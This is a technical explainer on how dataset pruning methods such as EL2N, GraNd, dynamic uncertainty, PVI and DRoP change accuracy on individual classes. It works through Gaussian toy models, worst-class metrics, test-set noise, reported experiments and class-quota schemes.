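| CIFAR-100 | 30.0% | 40.9% | 64.2% | 75.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 38.4% | 52.2% | 82.2% | 91.3% |

The square-root curve predicts that every error grows by a factor of 1.83. The average error on CIFAR-10 grew by that factor, but its worst-class error grew by a factor of 1.61, and the average errors on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet grew by a factor of 1.36. Worst-class accuracy fell by more points than average accuracy on CIFAR-10 (9.3 against 6.0) and by about as many on CIFAR-100. It fell by fewer on TinyImageNet, where the worst class's accuracy was already low. So keeping an equal share of each class can widen the gap between classes, as in the illustration, but doesn't always.

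### A changed class mix

To study the class mix separately, Vysogorets and colleagues used the two classes on a line described above. The easy class has mean μ₀ = −1 and standard deviation σ₀ = 0.5, and the hard class has mean μ₁ = 1 and standard deviation σ₁ = 1. The classifier is a single threshold t. It assigns everything above t to the hard class and everything else to the easy class. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The error rates of the two classes, which the paper calls class risks, are then

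R₀(t) = Φ((μ₀ − t) / σ₀) and R₁(t) = Φ((t − μ₁) / σ₁).

Training looks for the threshold with the lowest average risk, φ₀R₀(t) + φ₁R₁(t), where φ₀ and φ₁ are the classes' shares of the training set. Moving the threshold slightly to the right corrects some easy examples and misclassifies some hard ones. At the best threshold the gain and the loss cancel, which happens where the two bell curves, each scaled by its class's share, have the same height. Solving for that point gives a quadratic equation, and the larger solution is

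t* = [μ₀σ₁² − μ₁σ₀² + σ₀σ₁ √((μ₁ − μ₀)² + 2(σ₁² − σ₀²) ln(φ₀σ₁ / φ₁σ₀))] / (σ₁² − σ₀²).

With equal numbers of both classes, t* is about −0.17. The easy class then has an error of 4.8% and the hard class 12.1%, although neither is short of data.

The lowest worst-class error requires a different threshold. As the threshold moves, one class's error rises and the other's falls, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. Setting R₀ = R₁ gives

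t̂ = (μ₀σ₁ + μ₁σ₀) / (σ₀ + σ₁) = −0.33.

Both means are now 1.33 standard deviations from the threshold, and both errors are 9.1%.

An engineer can't usually set the threshold of a neural network directly, but can change the training data so that ordinary training finds t̂. At that point, the two classes are equally many standard deviations from their means, so their bell curves differ in height only because they differ in width. The easy class's curve is half as wide and twice as tall. Halving the number of easy examples makes the scaled curves equal in height, so the optimal mix is

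φ₀ / φ₁ = σ₀ / σ₁.

With this ratio, the logarithm in the formula for t* is zero, so t* equals t̂. Starting from 200 examples of each class and pruning to 50% density, the engineer would keep about 67 easy examples and 133 hard ones, chosen at random within each class. Vysogorets and colleagues simulated this on ten datasets of 400 points, and the average threshold was close to −0.33.

The formula also gives the result of other mixes. The averages below assume that the two classes are equally common in the test data.

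| Easy to hard examples | Threshold | Easy-class error | Hard-class error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | −0.02 | 2.5% | 15.3% | 8.9% |
| 1 to 1 | −0.17 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| 1 to 2 | −0.33 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 1 to 4 | −0.52 | 16.8% | 6.4% | 11.6% |

Equalising the errors lowers the worst class's error by 3 points and raises the average error by about 0.6 points. This increase is modest, but it comes entirely from the easy class, whose error nearly doubles. Pruning the easy class even more heavily gives it the highest error. Pruning the hard class more heavily, as keep-easiest does, moves the threshold in the opposite direction and widens the original gap between the classes' errors.

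The shift can be much larger when the classes overlap more. If both classes have a standard deviation of 1 and the same number of examples, each has an error of 15.9%. Randomly removing three quarters of one class's examples raises its error to 38% and lowers the other's to 4.5%, even with unlimited data.

The class mix is the easiest of the three effects to correct after pruning. Zhao and colleagues note that weighting each example by π_y / m_y restores the test data's class shares and removes the last term of their bound. Weighting can't recover the information in the discarded examples, though. In experiments by Rolf and colleagues, weighting small groups more heavily helped most when a group had very few examples, but it helped less than starting with a well-allocated training set.

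### Which examples remain within a class

The calculation above assumes that pruning removes examples at random within each class, which pruning by score does not do. Suppose the engineer instead removes every example within a fixed margin of its class mean, the rule that Vysogorets and colleagues applied to these two classes. With a margin of 0.5, the easy class keeps 32% of its examples and the hard class keeps 62%. This is almost exactly the 1 to 2 mix that should equalise the errors, but the threshold stays at −0.17 and the hard class's error stays at 12.1%.

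The next table starts with 1,000 examples of each class and shows why by listing how many training examples each threshold misclassifies.

| Training set | Easy and hard examples | Errors at −0.17 | Errors at −0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1,000 and 1,000 | 169 | 182 |
| Central examples removed | 317 and 617 | 169 | 182 |
| Same shares kept at random | 317 and 617 | 90 | 85 |

The removed easy examples lie between −1.5 and −0.5, and the removed hard ones between 0.5 and 1.5. Any threshold between −0.5 and 0.5 classifies all of them correctly, so removing them doesn't change the number of errors at those thresholds, and the threshold with the fewest errors stays the same. Random removal also takes out misclassified examples, including a larger share of the easy class's errors than of the hard class's. This changes the balance between the two kinds of error and moves the best threshold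 to about −0.33, where the classes have error rates of 8.9% and 9.2%.

The two pruned sets have the same size and the same class counts, but their worst-class errors differ by almost 3 points. Predicting a shift in the boundary from class counts therefore requires knowing something about which examples remain. The result also suggests that removing mostly easy examples from easy classes may do little for the hard classes, because those examples had little influence on the boundary.

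### How well the Gaussian argument carries over

The proof about central examples is based on the number of errors, but practitioners usually train networks with a smooth loss, to which correctly classified examples also contribute, so removing central examples can move the boundary. *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (2026) includes an experiment that fits logistic regression to two Gaussian classes using only examples far from the boundary, on the intuition that these give clear information about the class centres. Such examples don't affect an error count, so the exact result for central removal is best read as an extreme case.

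Vysogorets and colleagues show that the one-dimensional analysis also applies in many dimensions if each class spreads equally in all directions. But they also assume that the fitted classifier is close to the one that unlimited data would give. According to *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025), the classical theory is inaccurate when the number of dimensions is comparable to the number of examples. Heavy pruning brings a dataset closer to that situation.

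A single threshold is not strictly the best rule for these two classes either. Below −3.16, the hard class's wider curve rises above the easy class's curve again, so an ideal classifier would assign those points to the hard class. Almost no examples lie there, so using a single threshold barely lowers accuracy in this case.

The classes must also be far enough apart. For the optimal mix to work, the distance between the means has to exceed

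(σ₀ + σ₁) · Φ⁻¹(σ₁ / (σ₀ + σ₁)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. In the example, this minimum is 0.65 and the actual distance is 2. If the means were closer than 0.65, the lowest average error on the 1 to 2 mix would come from calling everything hard, and the easy class would have an error of 100%.

Equating a class's difficulty with its variance is the model's most doubtful step. *Balanced Data, Imbalanced Spectra* (2024) analyzes two Gaussian classes with different shapes and finds that a class's error depends on its spread in the direction the classifier uses. Spread in other directions makes a class more varied without making it harder. A class can also be hard because its mean is close to another's. Cats and dogs, for example, may have about the same spread, and under the model both would then get equal numbers of examples. Pruning trucks more heavily would not improve the boundary between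 cats and dogs. Vysogorets and colleagues found class variances noisy and hard to connect to accuracy in real networks, so their pruning method, DRoP, uses measured class errors instead.

### When a score rejects whole regions of the data

Removing central examples left the boundary in place, but other selections can permanently misplace it. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (Ayed and Hayou, 2023) analysed methods that give each example a fixed score and apply a cutoff. As the dataset grows, such a method keeps every example in one region of the data and none outside it, so collecting more examples never fills the gap.

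Ayed and Hayou call a pruning method valid if, as the dataset grows, the trained model's error approaches the lowest that the model could reach. Random pruning is valid. For problems with two classes, they prove that a method whose score uses the labels isn't valid when it keeps only a small fraction of the examples, provided that the model is flexible enough and that some inputs can carry either label. The theorem doesn't cover scores that ignore the labels, but the model still learns nothing about the region of inputs that pruning removes.

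Their logistic regression example shows how badly this can fail. An input on one side of the boundary might have the label 1 with probability 0.9 and the label 0 otherwise. They score examples with GraNd, using the true probabilities, which ranks examples by the gap between the label and the probability of a 1. At this input, an example labelled 1 scores 0.1 and one labelled 0 scores 0.9. Keep-hardest therefore favours examples with the less likely label, along with those close to the boundary, where both labels are about equally likely. In the version with two inputs, about 21% of all examples carry the less likely label. At 20% density, only these examples remain, so the most common label on each side of the boundary becomes the one that was less likely before pruning.

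The two classes are symmetric, so pruning keeps the same share of each. The class counts would look normal, even though a model trained on the pruned set learns to predict the less likely label.

As a remedy, Ayed and Hayou reserve part of the budget for a random sample of the rejected examples and weight that sample to represent all of them. If 20% of the data is kept and 10% of that budget goes to random examples, each one counts 41 times as much as an example chosen by score. This makes any score valid, but a valid score is guaranteed to give good results only with enough data. In the logistic regression test, the corrected GraNd needed only a third to a half as much data as random pruning to reach the same error, except at low density, and random pruning beat it when 10% of the data was kept. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, adding random examples consistently improved score-based pruning at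 low density. However, it beat random pruning only with a suitable mixture, which can be hard to find, and the advantage was not always significant.

These theorems concern overall error, not the gap between classes. They apply to very large datasets and sufficiently large models, but don't cover the case where the number of parameters grows with the data.

*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It studies two classes separated by a plane, with no label errors and many more examples (P) than input dimensions (N). With squared loss, error falls in proportion to 1/√P when training on all the examples, but in proportion to 1/P when training on only the 2N hardest. No other selection does better. With 40 dimensions, that means keeping 80 examples, however large the dataset is.

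The two results are compatible because "hardest" refers to different examples. In Dohmatob's model, the hardest examples lie next to the boundary and have correct labels, so they help locate it precisely. In Ayed and Hayou's logistic regression, many of them lie far from the boundary and have unlikely labels. Ayed and Hayou's tests fit this explanation: with enough data, GraNd did well on a noise-free dataset with a linear boundary, and at low density it did badly on datasets with nonlinear boundaries. Dohmatob's result also depends on a good score and plentiful data. When examples are scarce relative to dimensions, keeping easy examples works better, or keeping every example if the score is poor. Because the two classes in that model are mirror images, we can't infer from its optimal selection for average error what would happen to a hard class paired with an easy one.

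Pruning can also reject a small cluster within a class, such as an unusual breed among photographs of dogs. *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* (2025) describes Jo and Japkowicz's argument that unequal class sizes do harm mainly by creating such small clusters, which are hard to learn. Class quotas alone would not protect these clusters, because pruning could fill a class's quota from its larger ones.

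### Why discarding majority data can help

Removing examples from a large class can lower the error on a small one. In the Gaussian model, it does so by changing the balance of errors. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) describes another mechanism, which applies when the model fits its training data perfectly.

In that case, training a linear classifier with logistic loss leads to the maximum-margin classifier, which lies midway between the closest points of the two classes. In one dimension, the threshold is the midpoint between the highest example of the lower class and the lowest example of the upper class. Only these two examples determine the threshold, and a larger sample tends to contain more extreme examples.

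Suppose that the majority class has 10,000 examples around −4 and the minority class has 100 around 4, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest majority example is typically 3.85 standard deviations above its class's mean, and the lowest minority example is 2.51 below its own. These closest points are at about −0.15 and 1.49, so the threshold midway between them is at 0.67 instead of 0. This gives the minority class an error of 0.04%, more than ten times the 0.003% it would have with a threshold at 0. Both errors are small because the training data must be separable. If the engineer keeps only 100 randomly chosen majority examples, the closest points of the two classes are typically about equally far from 0, and the threshold returns to around 0.

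The benefit of discarding majority-class data depends on the tails of the class distributions. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that discarding this data lowers the worst-class error for Gaussian classes when the imbalance is large enough. It brings no such gain for uniform distributions. Even a modest sample comes close to the edges of a uniform distribution, so the larger class's samples extend hardly any farther than the smaller class's.

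The choice of examples also affects the threshold. If the engineer discarded the 9,900 majority examples farthest from the boundary, the classes would be the same size, but the threshold would stay at 0.67 because the majority example closest to the boundary would still be in the data. Weighting the classes differently wouldn't move a maximum-margin threshold either.

Chaudhuri and colleagues tested the idea on two image datasets that contain groups as well as classes. Waterbirds contains images of water birds and land birds, mostly on matching backgrounds, and CelebA contains celebrities' faces, which the model sorts by hair colour. They fine-tuned a network on all the data, then retrained only its last layer on a random subset with equal numbers from each group. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. Average accuracy rose from 89% to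 93% on Waterbirds and fell from 95% to 91% on CelebA. The gains were similar when they reduced the network's features to four dimensions, which is closer to the conditions of the theory. The network had already learned its features from the full dataset, so the experiment shows the value of balance only in the last layer and doesn't test what happens when the whole network trains on the smaller set.

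Changing a group's share of the training data doesn't always have a strong effect on its accuracy. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, fine-tuned models on datasets of fixed size while varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. On chest X-rays, accuracy for older patients was the same whether the data contained only older patients or none. On skin images, accuracy for one source of photographs was almost 10% lower when the data contained none from that source. Neither a group's original size nor its original accuracy consistently predicted the effect, but the effect was larger when the pretrained network represented the two groups very differently.

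Classes have less of this protection than groups because each class has its own label. A model can learn what a disease looks like in older patients from images of younger ones, since the labels mean the same thing in both groups. Images of dogs can help a model learn features that are useful for recognizing cats, but it still needs images of cats to learn which images to label as cats.

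## Measured losses: metrics and experiments

The same pruned model can look even or uneven across classes depending on which number a researcher reports. Vysogorets and colleagues describe classification bias with three numbers. If r_k is the accuracy on class k, they are:

- worst-class accuracy, min r_k
- the gap between the best and the worst class, max r_k − min r_k
- the standard deviation of r_k across the classes.

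All three describe one model on its own. To see what pruning did, one also needs the change in each class against a model trained on the full data:

Δ_k = r_k(pruned) − r_k(full).

The next table gives invented accuracies, in per cent, for a four-class classifier trained on the full data set and on three pruned sets, one each from rules P, Q and R.

| Training set | A | B | C | D | Average | Worst class | Gap | Standard deviation | Largest loss in a class |
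|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 96 | 90 | 82 | 60 | 82 | 60 | 36 | 13.6 | – |
| Rule P | 82 | 76 | 70 | 60 | 72 | 60 | 22 | 8.1 | 14 |
| Rule Q | 96 | 90 | 62 | 64 | 78 | 62 | 34 | 15.2 | 20 |
| Rule R | 97 | 93 | 86 | 56 | 83 | 56 | 41 | 16.1 | 4 |

Rule P gives the smallest gap and standard deviation, but only because A, B and C each lose 12 to 14 points, and no class gains. Rule Q gives the highest worst-class accuracy, but class C loses 20 points and replaces D as the worst class. Rule R gives the best average and no class loses more than 4 points, but the loss falls on D, which was already the weakest class.

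A hospital that needs a minimum accuracy for every disease would care most about the accuracy of the worst class. A company replacing a model already in use might care more about the largest drop in accuracy for any class. The gap between the best and worst classes and the standard deviation across classes are the riskiest metrics to use alone, especially after heavy pruning. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so once the weak classes are close to zero, further losses in the strong classes shrink both measures. If two classes fall from 60% and 5% to 30% and 1%, the gap shrinks from 55 points to 29.

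Measuring the change in each class's accuracy also has a weakness, because it uses the full-data model as the standard. That model's accuracy may already vary widely across classes, as it did for the network that Vysogorets and colleagues trained on all of CIFAR-100.

### Noise in the lowest accuracy

Worst-class accuracy is the minimum of many noisy measurements, so it tends to come out too low. Suppose that a test set has 100 classes with 50 images each, and that a classifier's true accuracy is 70% on every class. The measured accuracy of one class then has a standard error of

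√(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) = 0.065,

or 6.5 percentage points. With 100 classes, a few will be far below 70% by bad luck. From the binomial distribution, the expected lowest accuracy is about 53% and the expected highest about 85%. A researcher would report a gap of some 32 points for a classifier that is equally accurate on every class. With 500 test images per class, the expected lowest accuracy would be about 65%.

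These numbers are close to those in real experiments. Vysogorets and colleagues set aside half of each test set for validation, which left about 50 test images per class on CIFAR-100 and 500 on CIFAR-10. TinyImageNet and ImageNet have only 50 public validation images per class, so if those served as the test set, about 25 per class remained after the split. With 200 classes, 25 test images per class and a true accuracy of 60% in every class, the expected lowest measured class accuracy is about 33%.

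Averaging over several training runs reduces only the variation that comes from training. Every run uses the same test images, so if a class happens to have many odd ones, each new model will probably get them wrong again.

Comparing two models on the same test set cancels some of the bias in the lowest class accuracy, but random variation remains. In the example with 100 classes, the lowest accuracy varies by about 3 points from one test set to another, so a difference of 2 or 3 points between two pruning methods on CIFAR-100 could easily be due to chance. It is better to identify the weak classes on one half of the test images and measure their accuracy on the other half, so that the same chance errors don't affect both steps.

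The same kind of selection distorts measured changes in accuracy. Suppose an engineer trains two models on identical data with different seeds, then picks the ten classes on which the first model did worst. The second model will usually do a little better on those classes, because part of the first model's poor result was chance. If the engineer had pruned the data between the two runs, they could mistake this effect, called regression to the mean, for a benefit of pruning.

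### What to compare a pruned model with

A fair test needs at least three baselines. Comparing the pruned model with one trained on the full data gives the total accuracy loss. Random pruning to the same dataset size keeps roughly the same share of every class, so it shows how much of that loss comes from having less data. Random pruning within each class, with the same class counts as the method under test, shows how much comes from the changed class mix. Any remaining loss is due to which examples the method keeps within each class.

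A simpler version of the within-class baseline keeps the same fraction of every class. This differs little from ordinary random pruning when classes are large, but under random pruning the share kept from a small class can vary widely by chance. In a random 10% of CIFAR-100, the classes average 50 images and the smallest has about 34. A random 10% subset of the network traffic data of Tsai and colleagues would lose all 11 records of the Heartbleed attack about 31% of the time.

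The training schedule also matters, because with a fixed number of epochs, a smaller dataset means fewer updates to the network. Sorscher and colleagues tested this in *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) after pruning 20% of ImageNet with their cluster-based score. Top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the model's five best guesses, was 90.20% with the usual number of epochs and up to 90.56% with longer training. The difference is small, but when only 10% of the data is kept, a fixed number of epochs allows only a tenth of the updates. Random pruning on the same schedule also controls for the reduced number of updates.

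All the models being compared should use the same network. When Vysogorets and colleagues replaced a network of 20 million parameters with one of 125 million, average accuracy on the full CIFAR-100 rose by 4 points and worst-class accuracy by almost 10. Few pruning methods change worst-class accuracy by that much when most of the training data is kept.

### Removing a fifth of the data or less

In Appendix I of their paper, Sorscher and colleagues compared a ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on all of ImageNet with one trained on 80% of it. They chose the 80% in three ways: by EL2N averaged over 20 models, by the cluster-based score, and by memorization, which measures how much a model's success on an example depends on having trained on it. For each of the 1,000 classes, they plotted the accuracy of the network trained on the full data against that of the network trained on the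 pruned data.

With all three scores, per-class accuracy stayed close to the full-data model's. Sorscher and colleagues noticed that accuracy fell very slightly more on the classes that were already hardest. They call the test an initial foray into fairness, since the models had no particular intended use.

In the paper's main ImageNet experiments, each class was guaranteed at least half of the images that equal pruning would have left it. If the same minimum applied here, each class kept at least 40% of its images, so this result is weak evidence about pruning without such a guarantee.

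The extra loss on hard classes may also be regression to the mean. The plots have accuracy after pruning on the horizontal axis and full-data accuracy on the vertical axis. The evidence for the extra loss is that a straight line fitted through the classes runs slightly above the diagonal where accuracy is low. An ordinary fitted line would do that even if both models had trained on the same data. If true class accuracies had a standard deviation of 15 points, and retraining moved each measured accuracy by about 4 points at random, then for a class 40 points below average in one model, the line would predict an accuracy about 2.7 points higher in the other. Plotting two full-data models against each other would show how much of the effect is real.

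*Classification Bias on a Data Diet* (2023), by Pote, Adnan and colleagues, reported a more favourable result at similar densities. According to Vysogorets and colleagues, it found that when EL2N pruning kept 80% to 90% of the data, accuracy on the weak classes was higher than with full-data training. Zhang and colleagues describe the work as a preliminary analysis of how many examples each class keeps when EL2N and GraNd are used to find the hardest examples.

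An improvement of this kind is plausible. Keep-hardest pruning mostly removes examples from the easy classes, which can lose them with little harm. If a class keeps all its examples while the dataset shrinks to 80% of its size, its share of the training set grows by a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and the classifier predicts that class more often. But regression to the mean would also raise accuracy on the classes that did worst on the full data, so part of the gain could be chance.

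### Five pruning methods compared

Vysogorets and colleagues (ICLR 2025) ran a broader comparison, testing EL2N, GraNd, the forgetting count, dynamic uncertainty and k-center selection against random pruning. They used VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, VGG-19 on CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and averaged each result over three seeds. All the experiments together took about 45,000 GPU hours, which helps explain why they used only three seeds.

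The EL2N and GraNd scores are averages over several short training runs, but the other scores come from a single full run, so the rankings they produce probably contain more random variation.

No method was best everywhere. The next table gives average and then worst-class accuracy, in per cent, for the three methods with the most detailed published figures.

| Dataset and density | Random | GraNd | Forgetting count |
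|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, full data | 92.8 / 84.8 | – | – |
| 80% | 91.7 / 82.2 | 92.7 / 85.1 | 92.4 / 85.0 |
| 50% | 89.6 / 80.1 | 91.9 / 83.6 | 91.5 / 84.2 |
| 30% | 86.8 / 75.5 | 87.6 / 77.0 | 87.2 / 79.1 |
| CIFAR-100, full data | 70.0 / 35.8 | – | – |
| 80% | 68.2 / 33.0 | 69.3 / 39.0 | 69.4 / 33.3 |
| 50% | 64.8 / 30.1 | 58.5 / 31.7 | 65.2 / 34.0 |
| 30% | 59.1 / 24.7 | 40.4 / 12.3 | 56.1 / 26.3 |
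| TinyImageNet, full data | 61.6 / 17.8 | – | – |
| 80% | 59.7 / 17.3 | 60.0 / 15.8 | 60.2 / 15.2 |
| 50% | 53.6 / 10.0 | 48.7 / 12.4 | 48.1 / 9.5 |
| 30% | 47.8 / 8.7 | 30.4 / 1.0 | 25.9 / 1.0 |

GraNd and the forgetting count raised worst-class accuracy above that of full-data training in only 3 of 18 cases, all at 80% density. Two of the gains were 0.3 points or less, and the third, 3.2 points for GraNd on CIFAR-100, was about the size of the noise. The two methods did better on the worst class than random pruning at the same density in 12 of the 18 cases. Five of the six exceptions were on TinyImageNet. The other was GraNd on CIFAR-100 at 30% density, where worst-class accuracy was 23.5 points lower than with full-data training. Random pruning lost 11.1 points there, so a little over half of GraNd's loss came from its choice of examples rather than from the smaller dataset.

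Average accuracy and worst-class accuracy can rank pruning methods differently, so reporting only one gives an incomplete comparison. With half of CIFAR-100 kept, GraNd's average accuracy was 6.3 points lower than random pruning's, but its worst-class accuracy was slightly higher.

EL2N, GraNd and the forgetting count all remove more examples from the easy classes, as their class densities showed. Vysogorets and colleagues reported that EL2N and GraNd had relatively little classification bias. The forgetting count had slightly more bias but much better average accuracy, and it fell behind random pruning on CIFAR-100 only when it removed more than 60% of the data.

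Sparing the weak classes seldom improved the worst one, partly because of the choice of examples. In the Gaussian model, removing central examples changed the class mix but left the boundary in place. The choice of examples also mattered in the experiments. When Vysogorets and colleagues gave each class the number of examples that GraNd or the forgetting count had given it, but chose those examples at random, the worst class often did better than with the original method.

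A second possibility is that a different class is now the worst. Heavy pruning that keeps the hardest examples can remove so many ordinary examples from an easy class that it becomes the worst. The minimum accuracy alone doesn't distinguish this from a hard class that stayed hard, but the change in each class's accuracy would. An engineer should know which happened in order to choose between restoring an easy class's easy examples and getting more data or a better model for a hard one.

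### Dynamic uncertainty on CIFAR-100

Dynamic uncertainty, which deleted whole classes of CIFAR-100 at 10% density, is the clearest case of a good average hiding poor accuracy on some classes. Its average accuracy on CIFAR-100 was arguably the best of all the methods, but it did very badly on worst-class accuracy, the gap and the standard deviation. Vysogorets and colleagues found the same contrast with ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

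At low density, dynamic uncertainty prunes the hardest classes most heavily. Vysogorets and colleagues conclude that it probably loses accuracy on these classes and keeps its strong average accuracy by doing well on the easier ones.

Removing hard classes entirely can raise average accuracy, as a hypothetical calculation shows. A tenth of CIFAR-100 is 5,000 images, or 50 per class. Suppose that with 50 images each, ten hard classes reach an accuracy of 15% and the other ninety reach 40%, for an average of 37.5%. If pruning instead removes the hard classes and reallocates their 500 images, each remaining class has about 56. If error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, accuracy on the ninety classes rises to 43.1%. The average over all 100 classes rises to 38.8%, although accuracy on the ten removed classes is zero. With a much flatter curve, such as the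 exponent of 0.21 from the range Rolf and colleagues measured on some datasets, the average would fall by only 0.3 percentage points, to 37.2%, which few people would notice.

The strong average itself has not held up everywhere. Xu and colleagues tested dynamic uncertainty along with TDDS, a similar score. These are their average accuracies at 30% density, in per cent:

| Dataset | Random | Dynamic uncertainty | TDDS |
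|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.04 | 93.26 | 93.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.26 | 66.73 | 68.38 |
| ImageNet | 70.00 | 60.69 | 64.52 |

On ImageNet, dynamic uncertainty was more than 9 points worse than random pruning, and was already worse at 70% density. This conflicts with the ImageNet result of Vysogorets and colleagues. The two teams may have used different networks or computed the score over different windows of epochs, but neither paper resolves the discrepancy.

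Xu and colleagues tested ten earlier pruning methods on CIFAR-100 at 30% density, and only TDDS and dynamic uncertainty beat random pruning by more than 0.2 points on average. Someone choosing by average accuracy would pick one of these two, but both have seriously harmed individual classes in other experiments. When Hassan and colleagues used TDDS to remove half of the photographs in iNaturalist, accuracy on the worst class fell by 20 points.

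### Variation between classes after other scores

Later papers have mostly reported averages. *Label-Efficient Dataset Pruning via Semi-Supervised Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) includes class imbalance among its test conditions but reports overall accuracy. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* focuses on groups within the data.

Xu and colleagues measured the variance of accuracy across classes. When they kept the examples with the highest entropy scores, computed in the usual way, this variance grew quickly as they pruned more. With their held-out scores, it stayed lower and more stable. They argue that reducing the differences between classes partly explains their method's better average accuracy.

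The experiment supports a connection but doesn't establish a cause, because the two methods chose different images as well as different numbers from each class. The comparison also leaves out random pruning. Class accuracies can't differ much when nearly all of them are close to 100%, but they have more room to spread out as any kind of pruning lowers them, so some growth in the variance would be expected even from a random subset.

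### Detecting sexist text

Pruning by score can quickly remove a whole class from a two-class dataset, as an experiment with text shows. In *Sexism Detection on a Data Diet*, Bandyopadhyay, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024) trained the language model BERT to recognise sexist texts. They pruned between 5% and 60% of a training set of 4,676 sexist texts and 18,865 others, dropping the easiest examples, the hardest ones or a random selection.

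Randomly removing up to half of the data made no significant difference to macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into one score for each class and averages the two scores equally. Macro-F1 is a better measure than accuracy here because a model that labelled every text as not sexist would be 80% accurate on the test set while missing every sexist text. Its macro-F1 would be only about 0.45.

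Pruning by score could be much worse than random pruning. Dropping the hardest examples by EL2N score gave results close to random pruning until a quarter of the data had been removed. Beyond that, most of the sexist texts were gone and performance fell, as expected for a rare class with high scores.

With another score, pointwise V-information or PVI, the same class disappeared when they dropped the easiest examples. At a pruning rate of 20%, almost no sexist texts were left. PVI compares the probability that a model gives to the correct label after reading the text with the probability from a second model that receives an empty input:

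PVI = log₂ p(label | text) − log₂ p(label | empty input).

A high PVI means that the text makes the label easy to predict. The rare class looks easy because PVI compares the trained model with one given an empty input, which can learn only how common the labels are. That second model should give "sexist" a probability of about 0.2 and "not sexist" about 0.8. A text that isn't sexist can then have a PVI of at most log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32, however clear it is, while a sexist text can reach log₂(1/0.2), or 2.32. A sexist text ranks as easier than every text that isn't sexist once the trained model gives the correct label a probability above 0.25. Sexist texts made up 19.9% of the training set, so dropping the "easiest" 20% could remove nearly all of them and few other texts.

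The opposite policies, dropping the hardest examples by PVI or the easiest by EL2N, did not worsen the class imbalance, but neither beat random pruning on test data from the same sources as the training data. Dropping the hardest by PVI beat random pruning on an outside test set in which 48% of the texts were sexist, but not on another in which only 10% were. The apparent gain from pruning can therefore depend on the class mix of the test set as well as the training set.

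Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also tried a score based on how much an example's gradients vary. They standardised it within each class, subtracting the class average and dividing by the class standard deviation, so a single cutoff should prune the classes more evenly. Up to a pruning rate of 30%, the results were close to those of random pruning, whether they dropped the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring examples.

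### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between results comes from differences in density, the fraction of the data kept. The reassuring results come from experiments that kept 80% to 90% of the data, where individual classes had small gains or losses. The slight loss on hard ImageNet classes, the gains reported by Pote and colleagues, and the mixed results for GraNd at 80% density are compatible, and chance may explain part of each. The severe losses on balanced image datasets occurred at 30% density or less.

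Keeping most of the data protects a class only if the class is large or its scores are similar to those of other classes. The sexist texts were a small class with distinct PVI scores, and pruning removed nearly all of them even when it kept 80% of the data. In CIFAR-100, where each class makes up 1% of the data, pruning a fifth could delete twenty whole classes. Pruning with GraNd or the forgetting count did not do this, because their scores overlap between classes and because keeping the hardest examples removes more from the easy classes.

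Which examples count as "hard" also depends on the score. EL2N ranks most sexist texts among the hardest examples, while PVI ranks them among the easiest, so dropping the hardest examples removes sexist texts under EL2N but protects them under PVI. Similarly, keeping the highest-scoring images discards those that the query model never learns if the score is dynamic uncertainty, but retains them if it is the forgetting count.

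The way the query model is trained can reverse the outcome. Vysogorets and colleagues trained one with extra weight on the classes where it made the most errors and computed EL2N scores from it. Pruning by these scores produced some of the worst classification bias in the study, although they had expected a less biased model's scores to help. The weighting probably made the weak classes easier for the query model, which lowered their EL2N scores, so keep-hardest pruning removed more of their examples.

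## Class quotas: floors, equal shares and difficulty-based shares

A class quota sets how many examples each class keeps, so difficulty scores can only affect which examples are kept within each class. The engineer still has to choose what counts as fair: a guaranteed minimum for each class, the same percentage of each class, the same number from each class, or more examples for classes that are harder to learn.

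### Floors, equal shares and equal numbers

A floor guarantees each class a minimum and leaves the rest to the ranking. If the whole set has density d, the floor that Sorscher and colleagues used on ImageNet, half of an equal share, is

d_k ≥ d / 2.

These minimums add up to half of the budget, and the engineer fills the other half by score. In the earlier example with two classes of 1,000, keeping the hardest half left 115 examples of class A and 885 of class B. Equal pruning would leave 500 of each, so the floor is 250. The engineer would therefore keep 250 of A and 750 of B, making class B three times as large as class A instead of almost eight times.

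The floor shrinks as the density or the class size falls. At 1% density, a class of 11 records has a floor of 0.055 records, which doesn't guarantee that even one is kept. Very small classes also need an absolute minimum, like the one in Tsai and colleagues' class-proportional selection.

Equal shares keep the same fraction of every class, so the class mix doesn't change. Equal numbers remove any imbalance in the original dataset. The two rules give the same result on balanced data but can differ a lot on imbalanced data. Suppose one class has 5,000 examples, another has 500, and the budget is 1,100. Equal shares keep 1,000 and 100. Equal numbers would be 550 each, but the small class has only 500, so the engineer keeps all of those and 600 from the large class.

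Giving each class an equal share of the data can still leave large accuracy gaps between classes. Difficulty-based quotas aim to narrow those gaps by pruning more from the easy classes.

### How DRoP sets its quotas

DRoP, the method of Vysogorets and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Train a query model on the full training set and measure its accuracy r_k on each class, using validation images that it has not trained on.
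2. Give each class a raw share in proportion to its error, d_k = d · (1 − r_k) / Z, where Z is the average error weighted by class size. Dividing by Z makes the shares add up to the budget.
3. Cap any share above 100%, since a class can't keep more examples than it has.
4. Divide the excess among the uncapped classes, again in proportion to their errors, and repeat until no share exceeds 100%.
5. Choose the examples at random within each class.

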